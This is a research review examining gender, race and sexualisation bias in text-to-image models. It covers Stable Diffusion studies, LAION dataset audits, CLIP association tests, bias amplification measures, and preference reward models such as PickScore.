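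In January 2026, Doh and colleagues compared two generations of Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Their prompts give a race and a gender, usually with an adjective such as "happy" or "untrustworthy". The default pictures come from the prompts without an adjective. To test whether the default face had become prettier, they measured how much more it resembled faces the model had produced for "attractive" than faces it had produced for "unattractive". A positive score means the default is closer to "attractive".

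In version 2.1, the default faces of nearly every group leaned slightly towards "unattractive". In version 3.5, women's faces leaned towards "attractive" instead. When measured with a face-recognition model, women scored between +0.049 and +0.073, depending on race, and men between −0.011 and +0.014. When measured with CLIP, women scored between +0.003 and +0.021, while men still leaned towards "unattractive". The newer version also made both women and men look younger.

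No person rated any of these faces for attractiveness, so the result is about how the model depicts an attractive woman. It could also have arisen without any change in the default face, if the newer model draws "unattractive" people as cruder caricatures that are further from an ordinary face. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the small CLIP scores, because they treat all 40,000 pairings of 200 default faces with 200 "attractive" ones as independent evidence. The gap between women and men under the face-recognition model is larger and harder to dismiss.

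Doh and colleagues also ran an NSFW classifier on the full pictures, before cropping them to the face. It flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men in both versions. When the researchers looked through the pictures, they noticed that women had bare necks and shoulders more often, whatever the adjective. They think stricter selection of training pictures may have narrowed the range of faces, but the two versions also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

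The two studies conflict. Doh and colleagues' classifier flagged women more often than men, while Dinkar and colleagues' raters saw no difference between women and men with neutral descriptions. The classifier may explain part of this. Doh and colleagues acknowledge that NSFW classifiers may flag women too readily, and the tests of such classifiers on ordinary photos suggest the same. Framing may also matter, because Dinkar and colleagues asked for full-length photos while Doh and colleagues asked for a front view, and bare shoulders take up much of the frame in a picture that stops at the chest. The studies also used different sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Large and Medium). Having people rate the pictures that the classifier flagged would show how much of the gap between women and men is real.

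Earlier work on sexualisation does not resolve the disagreement, because it mostly used other kinds of prompt. Wolfe and colleagues, for instance, tested models with prompts that specified a girl of a given age. When a prompt specifies only an adult woman, the portrait probably shows more bare skin than a portrait of a man would, but it is unclear how often viewers would call it sexualised.

### Differences by race and gender identity

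An average for "women" can hide large differences between groups of women. Ghosh and Caliskan found such differences by accident in 2023, when Stable Diffusion 2.1 returned black squares for some of their prompts because its safety checker had blocked the pictures. The prompts asked only for a front-facing photo of a woman from a particular country. Ghosh and Caliskan then ran a separate NSFW classifier, which scored pictures from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.77 for pictures of Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. Pictures of Egyptian and Mexican women also scored high.

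Classifier error is a less convincing explanation here than for a gap between women and men, because every group compared consists of women. The classifier could still be reacting to skin tone, hair or the style of the photo, but Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the pictures and saw the same pattern. They attribute it to a long history of Western media presenting women of colour as exotic and sexually available. That explanation fits the result, but their experiment doesn't test where the association came from. The model dates from 2022, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models behave.

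The evidence is similar for people who are not cisgender, meaning that their gender differs from the one recorded at birth. *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) compared three image generators on prompts with different identity terms. The generators depicted some non-cisgender identities as less human, more stereotyped and more sexualised. Dinkar and colleagues found something similar in newer models. By their reading, when descriptions were neutral, non-binary people scored 0.43 points higher for sexualisation than women and 0.39 points higher than men. The word "non-binary" seems to have caused the difference, since the descriptions came from the same lists. This finding depends on the same question of direction as the others, so it needs a second study.

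*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) also examines race. It tests for adultification, the tendency to see Black girls as older and more mature than white girls of the same age. In the study, 192 people in the United States estimated the age of figures in generated pictures and rated how revealing the clothing was, from 1 to 5. The prompts stated a race and an age and included a word about appearance, so the study measures a difference between races rather than what models show by default.

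| Model | Black figures rated older by up to | Clothing rated more revealing by up to |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's image generator | 2.2 years | 0.27 points |
| Playground v2.5 | 3.5 years | 0.77 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No consistent difference | No significant difference |
| FLUX.1-dev | No consistent difference | No significant difference |

A model can treat the two races equally and still produce a bad result. Castleman and Korolova point out that it can close the gap between groups by raising the rate for everyone. For the two older ages in their study, overall clothing scores were higher on Stable Diffusion and FLUX than on the other two models.

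The studies differ too much to show whether the absence of a racial gap in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is progress since Ghosh and Caliskan tested version 2.1. Ghosh and Caliskan used a classifier to compare women of different nationalities, whereas the study of 3.5 Large used human raters to compare much younger figures of two races.

Meta's generator is the only closed commercial system in these recent tests. Castleman and Korolova ran their experiments between November 2024 and April 2025, and they left out Google's Imagen because it refused most requests for pictures of minors. Commercial services can change a model or rewrite prompts without notice, so a result from early 2025 may not apply to the current product. The male default in open models may not appear in a commercial service that adds a gender to the prompt before it reaches the model.

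### How people respond to pictures of their own group

Most of these studies count features of pictures and infer the harm. In *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, University of Washington researchers Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan instead asked people about pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They recruited 133 crowdworkers and 14 interviewees for different tasks, and only the interviews provide evidence about harm.

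The crowdworkers saw 50 pictures of "a person", chose 20 and arranged them from closest to furthest from what they would expect. The researchers compared these choices with how typical each picture was, measured by its average similarity to the other 49. If people had chosen at random, each picture would have been picked about 53 times. Four of the five most typical pictures were picked only 31 to 39 times. The picture that people most often put near the top ranked 40th out of 50 for typicality.

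Ghosh and colleagues see this as evidence of a wide gap between what users expect and what the model produces. There is a gap, but the crowdworkers also disagreed with one another. Only 19 of the 133 put even the most popular picture in the top two rows, so a model that always produced it would still have disappointed most of them.

The interviewees were eight women, three men and three non-binary people, all Stable Diffusion users. Each looked at two sets of 50 pictures generated from prompts that matched their own gender or nationality. A British woman had expected roughly equal numbers of women and men for "a person from the UK" but saw mostly men. A Bangladeshi woman looked at the pictures for "a person from Bangladesh" and said, "I'm literally not seeing any women here."

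Her reaction also reveals a weakness in the similarity scores. In the 2023 study, pictures of "a person from Bangladesh" were slightly closer to pictures of Bangladeshi women (0.58) than to those of men (0.56), which would suggest a fairly even mix. The interview used new pictures generated with the same prompt and model version. Similarity scores are a poor substitute for counting the women because two sets of pictures can look alike in clothing, lighting or background.

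The strongest reactions concerned sexualisation. The safety checker had blacked out eight of the 50 pictures of "a woman from Venezuela", and the Venezuelan interviewee was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task. She also objected to the visible pictures, some of which she found sexualised. A Mexican woman had only one blacked-out picture in her set but said the same about the rest. Some of the blacked-out pictures could be false alarms, since safety checkers also block harmless pictures of women. The women's complaints about the visible pictures don't depend on the checker, and they support the classifier results from 2023.

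The interviewers explained what the black squares meant and said that only a handful of prompts produced them. So some of the anger was a response to learning about this pattern, which an ordinary user who gets one black square would not know about. Ghosh and colleagues avoid treating one or two people as representative of a country. Fourteen interviews can show that these reactions occur and what triggers them, but not how common they are.

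The three non-binary interviewees raised concerns that an NSFW rate does not measure. One called the figures "women-lite" because their faces looked like those of people assigned female at birth. Another saw feminine faces with masculine features laid over them. When the researchers checked this, the pictures had similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.78 with pictures of women and 0.38 to 0.46 with pictures of men. The third worried that image models would entrench a socially constructed idea of gender, and hoped the models would one day show non-binary people as "normal people".

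Not everyone wanted an even split. An Indian man from a city saw only rural scenes in his pictures, and thought this made some sense because most Indians live in the countryside. He would have been satisfied with one or two pictures out of 50 that looked like his own life, but there were none. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh said much the same about hers. Both objected mainly to the absence of other groups, and less to the majority appearing most often.

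## How much comes from the training data, and do models exaggerate it?

A model that shows mostly men, or that sexualises some groups of women, may simply reproduce patterns in its training images. It may also make the imbalance worse, which researchers call bias amplification. Better data would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. Researchers need the training data to tell the two apart, but developers now often withhold it even when they release the model. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that Stability AI describes the training data of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only in vague terms. The direct evidence therefore comes from the LAION datasets and the early models trained on them.

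### What auditors found in LAION

For their paper *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched LAION-400M in September 2021, soon after its release. The dataset pairs about 414 million web images with their alt text, the descriptions web pages store for people who can't see the pictures. The researchers typed ordinary words into a public search page for the dataset. "Aunty", "Mummy" and "Latina" returned pornography, and so did "Asian" and "Nigerian", which don't mention women.

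The search page could have caused some of this, because it ranked results with CLIP, whose own associations might bring up pornography that is rare in the data. So the auditors also collected every entry whose caption contained a chosen word, and counted those whose caption or web address also contained any of seven sexual or abusive terms. The last column below shows how many of these matching entries LAION's filter had rated "unlikely" to be unsafe.

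| Word in caption | Entries | With a listed term | Of those, rated "unlikely" to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (of South Asian origin) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 79% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 38% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 59% |

String matching is a crude test, as the auditors acknowledge. Their list included "hot" and "adult", so a Desi recipe with hot peppers would count. If the check also matched parts of words, "photo" would count because it contains "hot". A pornographic picture with a bland caption would be missed. The auditors use the last column as evidence that LAION's filter was unreliable, but some of the disagreement may come from harmless entries that the word list caught. They also give no figure for a word that refers to men, or for the dataset as a whole, so it is hard to tell how unusual 28% is. Their search results establish that the dataset contained pornography and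 that ordinary words led to it, but the percentages are only a rough guide to how much there was.

Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for other groups using a different method. In *SoUnD Framework*, they ran a topic classifier on LAION-400M captions containing terms for sexual identities. Sexual topics were prominent for many of the terms, including "heterosexuality". They warn that removing sexual content could delete nearly half the entries for some identity terms.

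LAION then grew. For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of the later LAION-5B, which has over two billion pairs. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second and scored each with a program that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive language. The share of captions that the program flagged rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. That is an increase of about 15%, or five more captions in every 10,000. (Their headline figure of 12% is deliberately cautious, because it compares the top of one margin of error with the bottom of the other.)

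They conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but the two datasets differ in more than size. LAION's makers kept a picture and its caption only if their CLIP similarity score met a threshold, which was lowered from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger set. The lower threshold may have let in more bad captions.

The program looks for misogyny and racism in text, so its score doesn't measure how sexualised the pictures are, but the two overlap. About 6% of the pictures that LAION's image filter marked as unsafe had captions that the program rated as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. Training on such pairs exposes a model to hostile language about people alongside explicit pictures of them. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), by the same group, tested CLIP-type models trained on the two datasets. The model trained on the larger dataset was twice as likely as the one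 trained on the smaller to match Black women's faces with the label "criminal", and five times as likely for Black men's. This shows that changing the dataset can considerably alter a model's associations, though the test concerned race and crime rather than sexualised content.

### Who is in the pictures

Many captions don't mention the people in the picture, so searching captions can't show how many women and men are in a dataset. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues instead labelled people in the pictures, using a detection program and a purpose-built classifier. Of the nearly 200 million figures they labelled, 42% appeared to be men and 35% women. Most of the rest were too unclear to classify.

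The dataset also contained stereotypes. Among white people, the topics most distinctive of women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, while those for men included ice hockey, motor racing and management. Some unflattering associations concerned men, who appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. Captions of pictures of men were also more often negative in tone.

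Girrbach and colleagues write that the surplus of men in the training data explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. The surplus seems too small to be the only cause. About 55% of the people in LAION-400M are men, excluding those whose gender is unclear, but the image models in the same group's earlier study showed men in 87% of their pictures of people watching television. Something else must increase the imbalance, and the way people write captions is a good candidate, as the amplification studies below show.

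Developers also choose which parts of a dataset to use. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, about 1.2 billion pictures that an automatic predictor had rated as attractive enough. Taylor and colleagues compared that collection with the roughly 625,000 pictures in it that scored at least 6.5. Of the identity words they tested, "woman" and "women" had the largest increase in relative frequency under the stricter cut-off, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people became relatively less frequent.

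This shows that a dataset can contain plenty of pictures of women while a prompt for "a person" still returns a man. The words that accompany the pictures matter as well as the number of pictures. The finding doesn't show that the predictor prefers sexualised women. When Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on a collection of paintings, only 3 of 1,923 nudes scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits.

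### How a caption becomes an association

CLIP has two parts, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training adjusts both parts on large batches of captioned pictures, so that each picture's numbers point in nearly the same direction as its own caption's numbers and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

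If many captions containing "Latina" are paired with pornographic pictures, training moves CLIP's numerical representation of "Latina" closer to its representation of pornography, even when the captions don't mention sex. An image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder inherits this association, and its denoising network can learn it again from its own captioned training pictures.

To measure such associations, researchers use embedding association tests, which they adapted from a psychological test of how quickly people link concepts. The test needs two sets of pictures, X and Y, and two sets of phrases, A and B. For each picture, the researcher calculates

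s = average similarity to the phrases in A − average similarity to the phrases in B

and then compares the two sets of pictures:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across all the pictures

A d of 0 means that the two sets of pictures relate to the phrases in the same way. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. The training dataset predicted the results better than anything else they examined, and the model's architecture made little difference. This supports the view that associations come mainly from data. But the tests measured whether a model links a group with pleasant or unpleasant things, and a model can link women with pleasant things and still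 sexualise them.

### Four experiments on objectification

Wolfe and colleagues used association tests to look for sexual objectification in nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one, OpenCLIP, that was trained on LAION-400M.

The first experiment used the database of ten women photographed fully and partly clothed to test whether CLIP, like human viewers, links objectified women less with emotions. For anger, it compared 20 pictures of angry women fully clothed with 20 of the same women partly clothed, measuring how much more closely each set matched phrases like "angry woman" than phrases without "angry". When the expression was strong, seven of the nine models linked anger significantly more with the clothed pictures, with eff
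sizes of up to 1.37. Five models did the same for sadness. For happiness, the effect was mostly not significant.

The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture most affected how well it matched an emotion. On average, the maps highlighted only the face when the woman was fully clothed, but both the face and chest when she was partly clothed.

These results can be explained without attributing anything like a human attitude to CLIP. Shops and agencies that post pictures of women in underwear probably seldom describe the women's moods, so CLIP would learn that emotion words rarely go with such pictures. The outcome is still objectifying, because CLIP gives less weight to what the woman seems to feel. However, the database contains no men, so the experiment can't show that the effect is specific to women.

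The results also vary a great deal between models. OpenCLIP, the one trained on LAION, had the largest effect in every emotion test. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had no significant effect for anger or sadness, and a large effect in the opposite direction for happiness with a strong expression. The version of Stable Diffusion in the fourth experiment used ViT-L/14's text encoder, so the main result for CLIP models is weak evidence of what that version inherited.

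In the second experiment, Wolfe and colleagues checked whether the bias carries over into an application. They had Antarctic Captions, a program that relies on CLIP to describe pictures, write 1,000 captions for each photograph. Emotion words appeared less than half as often for the partly clothed women as for the same women fully clothed. For angry women who were partly clothed, words for anger appeared less than once per 1,000 captions.

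For the third experiment, the researchers collected 20 Google pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, leaving out any that were sexually suggestive. They then measured how closely nine models matched the pictures to phrases about sex and phrases about the profession. Relative to the phrases about the profession, women's pictures matched the sexual phrases significantly more closely than men's did in eight models for chief executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists, with effect sizes of up to 1.20.

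The numbers show only that the pictures leaned towards the sexual phrases relative to the business phrases, because s is the similarity to the first minus the similarity to the second. In an invented example, pictures of male and female executives both have a similarity of 0.15 to the sexual phrases, but the men have a similarity of 0.25 to the business phrases and the women 0.22. Then s is −0.10 for the men and −0.07 for the women, and with a standard deviation of 0.03 the test returns a d of 1, a large effect. All of that effect comes from the model linking the women less with business, since it links both groups equally with sex. CLIP probably treats executives as men by default, so some of the real effect may have arisen this way. Publishing the two similarities separately would show how much.

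In the fourth experiment, a classifier labelled as sexualised up to 73% of the images of girls generated by VQGAN-CLIP and up to 42% of those generated by Stable Diffusion. It labelled no more than 9% of the images of boys from either generator as sexualised. VQGAN-CLIP is an older generator that adjusts a picture until CLIP scores it as matching the prompt.

Only this last experiment examines what image generators produce, and results from CLIP alone may not carry over to them. *From Global to Local* (2025) measured bias in many CLIP models before and after they were connected to a language model, which is what other developers typically do next with CLIP. The models that were more biased at first did not reliably end up more biased. Image generators use CLIP differently, so they could behave differently, but the finding is a reason to test them directly. None of the four experiments compares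 a model's associations with a count from its training data, so they can't show whether the models exaggerate what they learned.

### How well the data predicts the model

Girrbach and colleagues used the labels for LAION-400M to make such a comparison for gender. They took thousands of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the training pictures whose captions contained it. They then generated pictures of "a sailor", "a homeowner" and so on with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, and calculated the share of women in those pictures.

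The two shares rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.80. A straight-line fit accounts for 63% to 64% of the variation among words in Stable Diffusion, and for 57% to 71% in one CLIP model, depending on the test images. The researchers summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from the data.

The fit shows that the data largely determines which words produce more women than others, but not whether the model shows too few women overall. If a model always showed exactly half the share of women in its data, so that 60% became 30% and 20% became 10%, a straight line would still account for 100% of the variation. The figure therefore doesn't show that the data causes two thirds of the bias and the model adds the rest.

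The remaining third may not come from the model either. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the counts from LAION-400M only approximate its data. Its text encoder was trained on OpenAI's private dataset, whose contents nobody outside the company can count. A word can also become associated with a gender indirectly, by often appearing near another word that has that association.

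### Do models exaggerate?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested exaggeration directly. They measured amplification for an occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. Each term measures the distance from an even split. A positive A means that the model is further from even than its data, and a negative A means that it is closer.

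The paper's opening example is about engineers. If women make up 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, then A = |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The model appears to exaggerate the imbalance a good deal.

But some training captions mention a gender, as in "female engineer", while the prompt says only "engineer". In the example, women make up 40% of the engineers whose captions name a gender and 10% of the others. (The two groups are the same size, which gives the overall 25%.) The captions that don't name a gender are closer to the prompt. If we compare the generated images only with the training images for those captions, A = |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0, so the model has reproduced the share of women in those images.

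The gap arises because people tend to mention a gender when it is unexpected. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women named the gender, but only 30% of those for men did. Captions that say just "mechanic" therefore go with pictures of men more often than mechanic captions do overall, and a user who types "mechanic" gets images that reflect this skew. If people treat "person" in the same way, this habit could also help explain how a dataset with 55% men leads to a strong male default.

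Seshadri and colleagues examined 62 occupations to see how much of the apparent amplification this accounts for. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and compared them with 500 training pictures. They then selected the training pictures in three stricter ways. One excluded captions with gender words. Another used the captions whose wording was closest to the prompt, which also removed some mismatches in meaning. A caption with "president" often refers to the president of a company or a club, while the model tends to draw a head of state. The third combined both methods. The table shows the amplification in percentage points for version 1.4.

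| Training captions used for comparison | Average of four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| No gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest to the prompt, no gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Careful matching removed about two thirds of the average amplification, though how much remained depended on the prompt. With "a photo of the face of", the amplification almost vanished, but with "a portrait photo of", half of it remained. Small changes in wording also affected the gender of the people shown. "A portrait photo of an attorney" returned mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" returned mostly women.

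In a last test, the researchers removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification when the model has to choose the gender, because many of the captions state it, and the model followed those captions 98% of the time. For the captions without gender words, the average was 2.05 points. So for occupations, these versions of Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced the imbalance in their data and added a little to it.

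### Why a small average can mislead

The formula can hide a model's male default because it treats a shift towards men in a mostly female job as an improvement. In an invented example, women make up 30% of the training pictures for one occupation and 70% for another, but 15% and 55% of the pictures the model generates. A is 35 − 20 = 15 for the first occupation and 5 − 20 = −15 for the second. The average is 0, even though the share of women fell by 15 percentage points in both.

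Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations where the majority gender changed between the training images and the generated ones. They would exclude a job with 55% women in the training data and 20% in the output, even though the two shares differ by 35 percentage points. Reporting a plain average of G − T alongside A would show whether this happened often.

Labelling errors add some uncertainty. The researchers used CLIP to label the figures in both sets of pictures, so errors that affect both sets equally would largely cancel out. But in tests by Teo and colleagues, CLIP's error on generated faces reached 9% of the true share. For a true share of 50%, that is 4.5 percentage points, about as much as the 4.35 points left after matching.

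Like the gender split itself, amplification depends on the generation settings. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small models on data with a known imbalance, including faces where nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. They then changed only the generation settings. The same model produced pictures that were less stereotyped than the data with weak guidance and few denoising steps, but more stereotyped with strong guidance.

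They repeated part of this with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As they raised the number of steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about 5% to just over 1%. An automatic score for picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. The figures from Seshadri and colleagues therefore describe only one way of running the model.

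If the model adds little, then most of the imbalance in its pictures was already in the captions and pictures that developers trained it on. Either way, a person who types "engineer" gets women in 10% of the pictures, but the source of the imbalance affects which fixes look promising. Adding pictures of female engineers may achieve little if all their captions say "female engineer", because "engineer" on its own would keep its male association. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

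### A different comparison with the same name

Several studies use "amplification" to mean the gap between generated pictures and the workforce, which can be much larger than the gap between the pictures and the training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion with US employment figures. On average, the share of women in the pictures was lower than in the workforce by 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in version 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in version 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of scientists in the employment figures but appeared in only 1% to 18% of the models' pictures of scientists.

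These gaps are consistent with the small amplification that Seshadri and colleagues found, because the gender balance in the web pictures may already have been far from that of the workforce. In that case, web publishers would account for most of the gap, and developers would have passed it on.

The employment baseline can also be misleading. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that 46% of cleaners are women, but this figure averages two groups, janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%). If a model draws janitors when asked for a "cleaner" and 20% of them are women, it is 26 points below the combined figure but only 9 below the figure for janitors.

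Girrbach and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for five newer models, separating male-majority from female-majority occupations. The models almost always exaggerated a male majority. When the majority was female, the Flux models exaggerated it more often than they reduced it, while the Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it. At least for Stable Diffusion, this fits a general shift towards men better than a general exaggeration of stereotypes. Averaging A over both kinds of job hides this pattern.

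### Why sexualisation remains open

No study described here makes the equivalent comparison for sexualised pictures. A study would have to compare the share of sexualised pictures among a model's training pictures of women with the share among the pictures it generates from similar text. The formula for A would not work, because 50% is not a neutral point for sexualisation. The simple difference between the two shares, calculated separately for women and men, would be more informative.

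Matching the captions would matter at least as much as it does for occupations, and it could move the result in the other direction. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of women, of which 100 are sexualised, and 90 of those have captions that mention it. Of the 910 pictures with ordinary captions, only 10, or 1.1%, are sexualised. If a model then sexualises 5% of women in response to ordinary prompts, that is half the 10% rate in the full data but more than four times the rate among pictures with ordinary captions. If the captions never mentioned sexual content, the right baseline would be 10%, and the model would have reduced the rate. Nobody has published how many sexualised pictures have captions that mention the sexual content, and the keyword-filled captions common on pornographic sites make the number hard to guess.

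The best evidence for a link to the training data is that sexualised images and sexual captions involve some of the same groups of women. In Ghosh and Caliskan's tests, Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly returned headshots for American and European women, but pictures that emphasised the body for Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women. "Latina" and "Desi" are two of the three words for which the 2021 audit found so many sexual and abusive terms. The match is suggestive, but the audit gives no figure for "British" or "American", the model was trained on a later and larger LAION collection, and both studies had reasons to look at these groups in particular. Repeating the caption count on the model's own training data, for every nationality that Ghosh and Caliskan tested, would show whether the match holds.

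## Does training on human preferences make images of women more sexualised?

After an image model has learned from web pictures, developers often adjust it using people's choices between generated images, and those choices may favour sexualised pictures of women. At least one widely used scoring model, PickScore, seems to give such pictures higher scores. It is less clear how much this affects the pictures ordinary users get, because the main experiment adjusted individual pictures instead of retraining an image model.

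### From choices to a score

PickScore was trained on 583,747 comparisons between pictures, made by 4,375 people in a web app. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and let them generate pictures from their own prompts. The app showed two pictures at a time, and users clicked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and this continued until the user changed the prompt.

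The researchers used them to train a reward model, which is a model that scores pictures for quality or human preference. PickScore is a version of CLIP, so it scores a picture together with its prompt. For two pictures A and B, it predicts

chance that the user picks A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If two images have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. PickScore was right on 70.5% of new comparisons, against 68.0% for human annotators who hadn't written the prompts and 56.8% for random guesses.

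The data show which picture a user chose, but not why. One user may pick a picture for its realistic hands and another for how little the woman is wearing, and training treats both choices the same. If users choose revealing pictures of women slightly more often than they reject them, the model can predict choices better by scoring such pictures higher.

Developers use reward models to filter training data, as Stability AI did with the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which learned from people's ratings of pictures. They also use them to fine-tune image models to produce higher-scoring pictures. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, and instead trains the image model to make chosen pictures more likely relative to rejected ones. According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), researchers tuned Stable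 Diffusion XL this way with over 851,000 Pick-a-Pic comparisons. A service can also generate several pictures and show only the one with the highest score. Researchers also report the scores as evidence that a new model is better, which encourages developers to build models that score well.

### Raising the score one picture at a time

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what reward models favour by changing pictures to raise their scores. They kept the prompt and the image model fixed and changed only the random noise the picture starts from. The program generates a picture, scores it, and works out which small change to the noise would raise the score. It makes that change and repeats the process 100 times:

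new noise = old noise + step size × (direction that raises the score, plus a term that discourages unusual noise)

The researchers then compared the first picture with the last. The prompts were for full-length photos of women and men, many of them doing everyday things, and none were for sexual content.

Almost any repeated adjustment might change how people look, so the researchers added a control score that was not trained on data. It measures how much fine detail a picture contains, using a formula based on the JPEG compression calculation. The main text says that the control rewards fine detail, while the formula in the supplement rewards its absence, but neither version contains information about what people like.

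PickScore raised both the NSFW rate and the amount of exposed skin more than any other reward model. Averaged over three image models, the NSFW rate rose by 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects. The largest rise for any pairing of reward model and image model was 25%, for PickScore with a fast version of PixArt-α.

These figures are percentage points. The researchers scored each picture 0 or 1 before and after, subtracted the first score from the second and averaged the differences. If 10 in 100 pictures of women were flagged at the start, a rise of 19% therefore means that 29 in 100 were flagged at the end, not 11.9. The paper also describes the increase for women as 2.7 times larger, which compares the two rises, not how often the classifier flagged women and men.

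The count includes pictures that the classifier rated only "low", and such classifiers make more mistakes on women. But exposed skin, which the researchers measured with a different program, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. They also show examples of figures losing clothing and taking up sexualised poses. The result for PickScore therefore seems real, though its exact size is uncertain.

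This pattern doesn't extend to every model trained on human preferences. ImageReward, which also learned from human rankings, and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor each showed a similar gender gap in the NSFW rate on only one of the three image models, SD-Turbo. The people who ranked pictures for ImageReward were told to consider accuracy, fidelity and harmlessness, while Pick-a-Pic users chose what they liked. That could explain the difference, although the two datasets also differ in their prompts, pictures and raters.

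### Changes in who appears

The same study tested whether raising the score changes a figure's race or gender when the prompt gives only an occupation. The image models rarely drew some combinations, such as a Black woman from the word "doctor" alone, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced each of eight combinations of race and gender in 15 occupations. They then raised the scores as before.

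With a reward model called HPS, 89.2% of the figures who weren't white at the start were labelled white by the researchers' classifier at the end. The share was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. More than 39% of the women also became men with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

Noise found by such a search may be fragile, so any further change might return the picture to the white man that the image model usually produces. The researchers partly addressed this by reversing the process to lower the score. Figures who weren't white then mostly stayed that way, which suggests that the scores themselves favour white figures.

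In a separate test, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing images, without altering them, from sets in which the people differed mainly in race or gender. In one set of faces, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men do, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do. Men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do, but women's faces did not score higher for jobs that mostly men do.

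The scorers HPS and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". A third scorer, VQAScore, ranked images of white people highest for flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones. The images differed in small ways besides race, such as earrings or background, but the racial rankings were similar across the datasets.

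These tests help explain why figures became white or male, but they can't explain the sexualisation because they didn't compare pictures of the same woman in more and less revealing clothes. Scoring such pairs for both women and men with PickScore would directly test whether it favours revealing clothes, and whether it does so more for women.

### Attractive faces score higher

The closest follow-up, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), edits faces instead of clothes. Its 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs removes most differences in image quality, and participants still ranked the faces they found more attractive higher. The effect appeared whether the instructions asked about "aesthetic preference" or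 "image fidelity/quality", but it was stronger for "aesthetic preference".

The researchers then used a program to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes, one at a time, and scored the results. For PickScore, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score (0.64), followed by youth (0.56). Attractiveness also came first for three of the other four preference models, but fourth for ImageReward (0.30). These attributes may overlap, since an edit that makes a face more "attractive" may also make it younger or add make-up.

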